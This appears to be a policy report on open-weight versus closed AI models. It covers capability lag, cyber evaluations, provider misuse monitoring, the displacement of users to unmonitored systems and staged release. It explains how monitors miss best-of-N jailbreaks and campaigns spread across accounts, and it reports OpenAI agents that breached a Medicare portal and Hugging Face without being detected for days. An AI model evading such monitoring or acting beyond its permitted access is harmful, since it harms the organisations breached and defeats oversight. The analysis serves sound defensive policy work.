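Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch compared the models on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it measured the time back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag rose to six months when the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the older leader's.

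Epoch warns that its method may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, adds that both Epoch and CAISI use simple testing setups, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

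The lag on cyber tasks was somewhat longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's general measure of the lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

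Later figures don't settle whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Barry's Epoch analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware cited a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models in general. It also reported that the gap might grow to nine months because Chinese labs were finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to distil US models.

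In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the frontier on December 3, and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Even a model with a short lag can be much less capable if the frontier has just jumped. On one index that Tom's Hardware cites, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 when the leading closed model scored 65.

### What a benchmark lag reveals about dangerous use

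A model can lag much further behind the leading models in a particular dangerous skill than it does overall. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76%. The US models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, but Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

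The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation for why Moonshot's model is weak at hacking. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for hacking help, so a dataset of its models' answers would contain few examples of such help. If this is right, safeguards on a hosted model can prevent a developer that copies its general ability from also copying some dangerous skills. But the explanation assumes the accusation is true, and Moonshot's model could be weak at hacking for other reasons.

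Average scores can also understate what a persistent attacker could do. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few to estimate that rate precisely. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas real defenders might notice the first failure.

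The tests also compared the models' capabilities, which differ from what the public can get the models to do. AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker open-weight model than from a stronger closed model that refuses the request, even when the measured lag is many months.

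Running the model can still be an obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, which was already expensive to run. Attackers who can't afford the hardware can rent access instead. AISI estimated that a full attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Hosts may at least be able to monitor attackers who rent.

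AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other dangers. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive questions than US models' safeguards did, but that doesn't establish that its answers would help anyone make a pathogen. A person would also need materials and laboratory skill, which a model's benchmark score doesn't measure.

The lag gives defenders with access to the strongest closed models time to look for weaknesses in computer systems and fix them before attackers get a comparable model without safeguards. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open-weight equivalents would arrive between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that it can't predict from its measurements whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

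## How wider use weakens monitoring

Wider permissions can weaken monitoring in two ways. A provider may see less of what each user does, for instance because a contract forbids it from keeping their prompts. Or it may see as much as before but get more warnings than its staff can check. A provider can address the second problem by hiring more staff or automating their work, but neither would let it review records that don't exist.

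### What a provider sees under hosted access

The provider of a hosted model handles every prompt and answer and knows something about who is asking. OpenAI collects account information, billing details and usage statistics from firms that connect their software to its models. By default, it also keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These logs may include prompts, responses and the results of automated checks.

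These checks mostly rely on classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as harmless or suspicious. Anthropic runs several versions of Claude as classifiers during a conversation, each looking for a particular kind of violation, and combines them with human review. A provider can then block a reply, disable one tool for an account that shows signs of misuse, or suspend the account. Suspension is more effective when the provider checks identity, because someone who signed up with only an email address can open another account in minutes, while a company that had to prove its registration will find it harder to return.

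Logs can reveal misuse that no single request would. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance, 300 of them have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier that reads each request separately may not flag any of them, while a log would show one account asking for the same thing 300 times. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many tasks that look ordinary on their own.

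### What the provider loses as permissions widen

Many firms buy access to a model from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than from the developer. The cloud company then has the customer's account and sometimes the logs. Anthropic requires Amazon Bedrock customers to retain some data, but says that this data stays with Amazon and that Google's platform works the same way. An attacker with accounts on several platforms might therefore leave partial records that nobody compares. But a developer can set conditions for resale. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default required data to be kept for 30 days for its most capable models on every platform that offers them.

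Monitoring is also harder when firms build their own products on a hosted model, because the developer may see one account with thousands of people behind it. If such a firm opts out of having its content logged, OpenAI makes the firm responsible for its users' compliance with OpenAI's policies.

Under zero data retention contracts, the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed a request. Automated checks still run, and Anthropic keeps their results. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks under such contracts evaluate each interaction individually. These checks can catch a plain request for malware but miss a campaign spread over many requests.

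OpenAI and Anthropic both announced a compromise in the summer of 2026. Under OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, customers keep their content on infrastructure they control, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Software looks for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, in which alerts go to the customer, whose own staff investigate them.

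These systems could restore much of the ability to monitor activity across requests, but they leave human review to the customer. That is reasonable for a bank worried about a rogue employee or stolen credentials, but it works badly if the customer is itself the attacker, such as a front company set up to get access. OpenAI can still act based on the alert's category. It may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer and have people read the content its classifiers flag, if it judges this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

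Installing a model on a customer's own machines weakens monitoring further, because the requests never reach the provider. A developer could require the customer to keep logs and accept audits, but it would depend on the customer to report honestly. It also couldn't cut off access quickly unless it had designed the software to need regular renewal.

When a hosted agent uses tools, its provider sees the commands the model issues and the results that come back, but often can't see what happens on the other systems involved. OpenAI notes that data an agent sends to outside services falls under those services' retention policies. Agents also produce far more to check, since one instruction can lead to hundreds of actions over several hours. An agent can also cause harm when its user has done nothing wrong, for example by continuing to act after being told to stop, and vetting customers more carefully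 wouldn't prevent that.

However, more autonomy doesn't have to mean fewer records. OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention on its dedicated service for agents, although another of its services that lets customers give models tools qualifies for it.

Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use them, and governments lose information too. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, argue that decision-makers then know less about who uses a model and how, which makes it harder to judge what malicious actors can do. Officials therefore lose evidence about two terms in the first section's formula, the number of actors with the capability (N) and the harm each would do (h). They could overestimate or underestimate the danger for a long time without finding out.

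### More alerts than reviewers can check

A provider that keeps all its logs can still have too much to review. Suppose a hypothetical provider's detector flags 95% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. Its reviewers can check 20,000 alerts in a given period. If there are more, they check a random 20,000. Their judgments are always correct.

| | 10 million accounts | 100 million accounts |
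|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Malicious accounts flagged | 950 | 4,750 |
| Honest accounts flagged | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Total alerts | about 10,950 | about 104,750 |
| Alerts reviewed | all | 20,000 |
| Malicious accounts caught | 950 | about 907 |
| Share of malicious accounts caught | 95% | about 18% |

The newcomers are less likely to be malicious than the original users, so the malicious share of all accounts falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. But the reviewers catch fewer attackers than before. The number who escape rises about 82-fold, from 50 to about 4,090, because there are five times as many attackers and each is about 16 times as likely to escape.

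Reviewers spend most of their time on honest people because honest accounts are so numerous. Even at a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, these accounts produce about 10 false alarms for every real one when there are 10 million accounts, and 21 when there are 100 million.

The fall to 18% assumes that the provider hires no more reviewers. With ten times as many accounts, it would probably earn much more, and it would need only about 5.2 times as many reviewers to check every alert. The provider could afford to hire them but might still be slow to do so, because it pays for review while much of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Review can also lag when the company itself would benefit from keeping up, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

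### Can better detection restore the balance?

A better detector would solve the problem if it cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.015% while still flagging 95% of attackers. It would then produce no more than 20,000 alerts.

A provider can also reduce false alarms immediately by requiring stronger evidence before it flags an account, though the detector will then miss more attackers. Suppose the stricter setting flags 0.015% of honest accounts and 70% of malicious ones. The reviewers could check all of the roughly 18,500 resulting alerts and would catch 70% of the attackers. That is nearly four times as many as the same staff caught with the same detector when they picked alerts at random.

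Ranking alerts by risk may do better still. If the 20,000 most suspicious alerts include four fifths of the flagged attackers, the reviewers catch 3,800 attackers, or 76% of the total. But ranking works best on people who behave like attackers the provider has seen before. OpenAI warns of bad actors who coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research, and their accounts might rank low. If the most dangerous attackers are also the most careful, catching 76% of attackers could prevent much less than 76% of the harm.

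AI reviewers could check every alert and pass only the serious ones to people. If an AI reviewer passes on 95% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones, the human reviewers get about 14,500 alerts, which they can handle, and catch about 90% of the attackers.

This depends on the AI reviewer noticing things that the detector missed. If both are similar models reading the same text, the reviewer will often repeat the detector's mistakes about honest accounts. If the AI reviewer dismissed only half of the false alarms, about 54,500 alerts would remain, and people picking from them at random would catch 33% of the attackers. The provider could instead let the AI suspend accounts without human approval, but each mistake would then cut off an honest customer. Anthropic says human reviewers still help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, even as automated review improves.

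Some monitoring needs no reviewers. A classifier can block a dangerous request immediately, and a mistaken block usually harms an honest user less than a suspension would. So the review problem mainly affects misuse that only becomes visible across many requests or accounts.

The replies are largely right about hosted use. A provider can serve many more people without losing much of its ability to catch misuse, as long as it spends enough on detection and review. But reviewers can only confirm what a detector flags. If a no-retention contract cut the detector's catch rate from 95% to 40%, even unlimited reviewers could catch no more than 40% of attackers.

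### How long detection took in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long detection can take. Both involved OpenAI's own agents during internal work, so neither shows how well a provider monitors its customers.

One of the agents gained access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on June 19 Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on September 10, and the agency's staff read the email the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from June 18, the US date of the incident, to the email. About a third of that time passed after OpenAI had documented the incident,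 so faster detection would have removed only part of the delay.

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, lasted from July 11 to July 13. According to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, Hugging Face detected an attack by an autonomous AI agent and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI realized that the agent was its own. The two companies first communicated about the attack on or around July 20, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

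In both cases OpenAI had records of what had happened, but took days or weeks to find the relevant ones. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days* cites four people familiar with OpenAI's training process, who said that the company often runs many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to monitor the resulting data. This resembles the review problem, but with agent runs instead of customer accounts.

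The Medicare dates also suggest that keeping logs for 30 days may not be enough. If a customer's agent had done the same thing on June 19 and no classifier had flagged it, a provider following the usual 30-day limit would have deleted the logs around July 19, before a review in August could examine them.

Two cases can't establish a typical delay. They became news because they were serious, while an agent that a provider stops within a minute may never be reported. But if a developer can take this long to discover what its own agents did, it would be unwise to assume that it discovers customers' misuse quickly.

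### What monitoring costs users

Monitoring requires people or software to read what users write, and most of those users have done nothing wrong. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI monitors ChatGPT with both automated systems and human reviewers. In the example with 100 million accounts, about 19,100 of the 20,000 accounts that reviewers examine belong to honest users. Providers can limit the intrusion. For example, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read the conversations it retains under its rule for businesses, and it records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

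For businesses, the larger problem is often confidentiality. Law firms hold privileged documents, and drug companies hold safety reports that only certain people may see. A firm that lets an AI provider keep such data may also have to notify its customers and change their contracts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group spent months working with Anthropic to settle who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look.

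Competition also affects how much monitoring a provider can demand. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies on August 19, when OpenAI presented its system. Anthropic announced its own system on September 1 and offered eligible customers zero retention until that system was ready. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days' retention as the default and described the exception as temporary. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change, which the article calls a reversal after pushback from businesses. Competition may have led both companies to find a more private way of monitoring, but it could also reward a provider that monitors less.

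Monitoring can also delay adoption. Firms that couldn't accept Anthropic's retention rule in June had to wait nearly three months for an exception. In the meantime they could keep using older Claude models without retention.

Honest customers may lose more time if a provider flags them by mistake. Under OpenAI's private system, the company doesn't see the content behind an alert, so a customer who appeals may have to reveal the material the system was meant to protect. Customers who store their own monitoring data under Anthropic's system must also pay their cloud provider for the storage.

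Monitoring also gives a provider power over its customers. The provider decides what counts as misuse and can suspend a firm that has built its business around the model. Anthropic may change or withdraw its zero-retention exception, including in response to misuse. A firm that runs a model locally avoids this dependence, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that it can also keep using the same version indefinitely. Kembery and colleagues warn that overly restrictive access could centralize power and hold back safety research. If these drawbacks lead customers to switch to a model that nobody monitors, stricter monitoring can leave the provider seeing less of what people do with AI.

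## When restriction moves users to unmonitored systems

A restriction on a monitored AI system prevents less harm if the people who lose access get similar help somewhere else. Some will give up on the task, some will use another monitored model, and some will download open weights. Displacement is the movement of users from a monitored system to an unmonitored one when the monitored system becomes more expensive or closes. With enough displacement, a restriction can increase total harm.

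### Channels and their relative cost

RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) examines the demand for AI capability, which it says researchers have studied far less than supply-side controls such as export restrictions and licensing. In its formal model, users choose among access channels based on relative cost, and policy works by changing those costs. The central question is when such a change reduces uncontrolled proliferation, has no effect on it, or makes it worse.

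Identity checks, approval delays and the risk that a government will suddenly cut off a model all make hosted access less attractive, whatever its price. Open weights have different drawbacks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of withholding open-weight models, notes that firms that adopt these models must handle deployment and maintenance themselves. A government can therefore steer users toward monitored systems by making those systems cheaper or easier to use, or by making the alternatives harder to use. If it only adds conditions to the monitored systems, it pushes users toward unmonitored ones.

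Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restriction without a monitored alternative sends users to informal tools, offshore providers and smuggled chips. Subsidized access to a monitored cloud would keep more of them on monitored systems, though Gomes expects people who specifically want to evade oversight to leave anyway. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This suggests that some employees get around bans, but it doesn't show how many, since a leader who suspected only one employee would count toward the 69%. Employees who use a banned chatbot also escape only their employer's monitoring, because the chatbot's provider can still keep logs.

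### The break-even point

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 people use a monitored model and 100 use an unmonitored one. Each monitored user adds 0.1 units of risk (expected harm), and each unmonitored user adds 1. A government then tightens the conditions for using the monitored model, and 200 users leave it. Eighty switch to open-weight models, and the other 120 stop using AI for this purpose.

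| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored users | 900 | 700 |
| Unmonitored users | 100 | 180 |
| Risk from monitored users | 90 | 70 |
| Risk from unmonitored users | 100 | 180 |
| Total risk | 190 | 250 |

The restriction removes 20 units of risk from the monitored channel and adds 80 to the unmonitored one. An official who looked only at the provider's logs would see less misuse, even though total risk had risen by almost a third.

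Let d be the displaced share, the fraction of departing users who move to the unmonitored channel. Each departure removes 0.1 units and adds, on average, d × 1 units. Total risk therefore rises when d is above 0.1, or 10%. In general, a restriction backfires if:

d > risk of a monitored user ÷ risk of the same user when unmonitored

In the example, d is 40%, four times the break-even level. The number of people who leave affects the size of the change in risk but not its direction.

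Better monitoring lowers the break-even point, which is the share of departing users who can move to unmonitored systems before a restriction backfires. If both channels offer equally capable models, the break-even point is 50% when monitoring prevents half of the harm, 10% when it prevents 90%, and 1% when it prevents 99%.

A weaker substitute raises the threshold, because a displaced user can do less harm with it. If the open-weight model allows half as much harm as the restricted model would without monitoring, the threshold doubles to 20%. If it allows a quarter as much, the threshold is 40%, and the restriction in the example leaves total risk unchanged. If it allows a tenth as much, the restriction can't increase risk even if everyone who leaves switches to the open-weight model. Since open-weight models tend to catch up within months, a restriction that reduces risk when a new capability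 appears can increase it later.

The example also assumes that the other 120 users stop. If they all moved to an equally capable model with equally good monitoring, they would still add 12 units of risk, and the total would be 262. The restriction would then have no benefit to offset the risk from displaced users, so even one would make it counterproductive.

### What keeps users where they are

Hosted frontier models can cost many times more than open-weight ones. In June 2026, a million tokens of output (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes) cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $3.48 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. But price gaps don't always make people switch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers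 can easily change models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of its tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, although open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. One obstacle to switching is that users can't easily move their chat history, and the personalization based on it, to another provider.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. The study compared different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which can hide part of the effect of price. The result therefore doesn't establish that making monitored models slightly more expensive would drive away few users. A firm might react much more strongly if its current model became more expensive and a cheaper one did the same job.

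Many developers would also have to set up a replacement first. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of its data.

These obstacles have not stopped a large shift on OpenRouter. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US labs accounted for only 23% of its traffic, although their absolute use was still rising. Token counts exaggerate the shift in spending because open-weight models are cheap. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, open-weight models earned about 15% of the dollars spent on OpenRouter, roughly a third of their share of tokens. OpenRouter's figures also exclude what customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as the investor Tunguz points out.

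A survey of 400 US business decision-makers, commissioned by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, found a smaller shift. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), the share of open models rose to 19% in 2026 from 11% a year earlier. The article's growth figures imply that these are shares of tokens. At the reported average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, 19% of tokens would be only about 4% of spending. Chinese models received 89% of the money spent on open models.

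Substitutes work better for some tasks than for others. Most corporate work doesn't require the smartest model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). DoorDash, a US delivery company, gives "lower-level work" to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and keeps Fable for the hardest tasks. Restricting routine use could therefore move many firms to substitutes, since cheap models already do that work well. Restricting the most advanced capabilities would probably move fewer, because fewer firms need them and the substitutes are worse.

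### What firms did after the June 2026 restrictions

In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone until July 1. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than double the figure at the end of May. It attributes part of the rise to companies' fear of further suspensions.

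However, the shift began well before the order. Global Times' *Chinese AI-powered large-language models gain traction among foreign firms*, citing CNBC, reports that Chinese models had received more than 30% of US companies' OpenRouter tokens every week since February 8, compared with an average of 11% over the previous 12 months. The release of GLM-5.2 in mid-June could also explain part of the rise. Nikkei's token counts cover all of OpenRouter's more than 8 million users, so they can't show how much US firms' use rose that month.

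Firms that switched in June mostly talked about cost. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its AI use to Chinese models, and its chief executive said this and other steps had cut AI spending nearly in half. Lindy, a US start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4. Its chief executive said the change saved millions of dollars and improved performance on many tasks.

Payment records give a better picture of ordinary firms. Ramp tracks its business customers' spending and measures how many of them pay for model-serving platforms, which offer many models, including open-weight ones. The figures below come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

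| Month in 2026 | Share of AI-spending businesses that paid for these platforms |
|---|---|
| January | 4.5% |
| June | 5.8% |
| July | 6.1% |
| August | 6.4% |

The share did not jump after the suspension. It grew by about 0.26 percentage points a month from January to June and by 0.3 points a month over the next two months. In June, 96.4% of the businesses that paid for these platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so most had added a supplier without leaving the old one. They were also heavy users, spending a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that paid for AI.

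Ramp's measure can overstate the use of open models because it counts firms that use the platforms only for closed ones. But it would probably miss a firm that runs downloaded weights on its own machines, which is the hardest kind of use to monitor. For example, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters moved some document-review work from Claude to an in-house model based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The company announced the change in August, after Fable had returned, and its technology chief stressed lower cost and specialization.

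Switching to an open-weight model also isn't always displacement, because a cloud company or model-serving platform that hosts the model can still monitor its customers, although it may not look for misuse as carefully as the original developer did. A Chinese host can also monitor its customers, but it may not help US officials. Counting all these customers as unmonitored would overstate d.

The June episode was also a mild test. The suspension lasted less than three weeks and covered two models, so firms could use older Claude models or buy from OpenAI. Few firms may have depended on Fable, which made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic in the month after it returned. A long ban on every strong hosted model could displace far more users.

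### Predictions and stated plans

Many claims that restrictions drive firms to Chinese models are predictions. Within days of the June order, Gordon quoted the analyst Neil Shah as saying the order would "push scale for Chinese open-source models". The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported that developers and businesses were reassessing their dependence on US technology. The American Conservative's opinion piece *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that blocking legitimate foreign customers redirects their demand to competitors, but gives no data on switching.

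Such plans could still matter because a large firm may take months to test a new model and change its contracts. Thomas Vallianeth, an Indian lawyer, told Business Standard that company boards would start to treat access to models as a supply-chain risk. He recommended using suppliers from more regions and investing in open-weight models that firms host themselves. But firms and governments can also diversify by adding another monitored provider. Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity.

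China could also weaken the substitute. Business Standard cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to future frontier models, but had not decided anything. Existing downloads would keep working but fall further behind the frontier. This would raise the displaced share at which a US restriction backfires.

### Why the average user can mislead

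Most displaced firms are harmless. If Coinbase writes code with a Chinese model, it doesn't become more likely to attack a hospital. The break-even calculation, like the first section's formula, uses an average, but the people who leave may not be typical.

Suppose all the risk from the 900 monitored users comes from 9 malicious ones, who each carry 10 units when monitored and 100 when unmonitored. The average across the 900 is still 0.1. If the 200 users who leave are all harmless, total risk stays at 190 even if every one of them switches to open weights. If 2 of the 200 are malicious, total risk falls to 170 if both give up and rises to 370 if both switch, whatever the other 198 do. The 10% threshold still applies, but only to the malicious users, and data on firms are weak evidence of what malicious users do.

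Malicious users may switch more readily than firms, since they want to avoid monitoring and don't need approval from a legal department. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined posts on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models locally, and found that members wanted control, privacy and freedom from safety filters. People usually have innocent reasons for wanting these things, but a criminal would value them too.

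However, criminals who care most about avoiding monitoring may already have left. Those who remain may need the stronger model or lack the skill and hardware to run another. Forum members also complained that open models generally lagged behind proprietary ones. If malicious users face the same problem, a restriction could stop some of them while the gap lasts.

Harmless firms can still add some risk when they switch, because their agents can cause accidents that the developer no longer sees. Their spending can also help improve the substitute. Nolan cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue that US cloud companies would earn from services based on Kimi K3. If harmless customers fund a better open-weight model, malicious users can download it too.

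## Delayed and staged release: who gains time

A developer that holds back a dangerous model gains time only against people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A state agency may steal the weights or find a substitute within months, while a small hospital's security team waits for the developer to grant it access. The delay then mainly affects people who would have used the model for defense. Developers try to avoid this by giving defenders access first.

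### Four release policies

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey compares four policies for a lab that has just finished a model useful to both attackers and defenders:

- Controlled access: the lab hosts the model or admits only approved users.
- Defender-first window: selected defenders get the model immediately, and the lab publishes the weights after a set period.
- Safeguarded open weights: the lab publishes the weights immediately, with default safeguards that skilled users can remove.
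- Minimally restricted open weights: the lab publishes the weights immediately, with few safeguards.

Commey distinguishes two kinds of attackers. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminal groups, look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are the many separate organizations and volunteers who maintain software.

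Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at a rate of λS per year and defenders at a rate of λD, so their average waits are 1/λS and 1/λD years. Commey's baseline sets λS at 0.95 and λD at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. These rates, like all of his baseline values, are illustrative assumptions. Both would rise as the cost of acquiring a capability falls.

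### Whom a restriction delays

Commey adds up the time each group has access under controlled access, giving less weight to later years. As a share of the total for a group that had the model from the start, this comes to:

access under restriction = λ / (λ + ρ)

Here ρ is the discount rate. At the baseline value of 0.35, access two years from now counts about half as much as access today. Adversaries get 73% of full access and defenders get 67%. Because this share of full access always rises with λ, restriction gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when λS > λD.

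If the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, immediate release adds more capability to the defenders, because more of them would otherwise still lack a substitute. The probability that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). At the baseline rates, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack one after a year without release.

Neither result is enough to justify release, because both compare access and leave out what people do with it. Release still gives the model to adversaries who would otherwise lack it, and one attack could do more damage than many defenders prevent. The model may also be more useful for attack. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. After a year, release then adds slightly more to adversaries' capability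 (0.68 units) than to defenders' (0.61 units).

Opportunistic attackers also have almost no way to get a substitute while the model is restricted, so release gives them nearly its full benefit. The lab can't recall the weights if the damage is worse than it expected.

Release can add more capability to adversaries than to defenders even when adversaries are the slower group. If λS is 0.2 and λD is 1.5, it adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders after a year.

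### The threshold for broad release

Commey also derives a threshold for λS above which broad release beats controlled access. This uses a simplified version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to adversaries' access. Let H be the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. Let G be the net value of everything else that changes with release: the benefits to ordinary users and the improvement in defense, minus opportunistic misuse and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. His condition can then take this form:

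release is better if G > H × ρ / (λS + ρ)

The fraction on the right is the share of the adversaries' harm that control still prevents. It shrinks as they find substitutes faster.

| G as a share of H | Release is better if adversaries' average wait for a substitute is below |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 3.8 months |
| One quarter | 11 months |
| One half | 2.9 years |

If G is negative, no threshold exists, and control is better no matter how quickly adversaries find substitutes. The argument that adversaries "will get it anyway" therefore supports release only if release does more good than harm, leaving aside its effect on them. If G is larger than H, release is better even if adversaries would never have found a substitute.

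Commey shows that the threshold usually falls when defense benefits from many independent participants. A volunteer who maintains an obscure library may know things about it that a large security company doesn't, so giving the volunteer the model can be worth more than giving the company another copy. A lower discount rate also lowers the threshold, because a delay of some months then matters less relative to what happens afterwards.

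### How much a head start can achieve

A defender-first window is useful only if defenders turn their access into working protection before adversaries get a substitute and before the lab publishes the weights. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, and τ the length of the window in years. The probability that a typical defender finishes in time is:

P = μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

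The first factor is the probability that the defender would beat the adversary if the window never closed. The second lowers that probability to account for the window closing. With Commey's baseline values (μ = 2.5, λS = 0.95), a half-year window gives P = 0.60. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λS = 4), even a one-year window gives P = 0.11.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average wait | P, 3-month window | P, 6-month window | P, 1-year window | P, no time limit |
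|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 4.8 months | 3 months | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 24 months | 12.6 months | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 24 months | 3 months | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Helping defenders work faster can achieve more than extending the window. The slow defenders in the third row have a probability of 0.18 with a six-month window. Removing the time limit raises it to 0.34, while cutting their average deployment time to 4.8 months raises it to 0.60.

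If an adversary waits for an open-weight equivalent, the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured on cyber tasks would put λS between about 1.7 and 3. With the faster defenders, a six-month window would then give a probability between 0.43 and 0.52. But Commey warns that the lag between release dates can differ from the time an actor needs to obtain and use a substitute. His formula also ignores patches that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders, which could end the head start early.

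### Which policy does best

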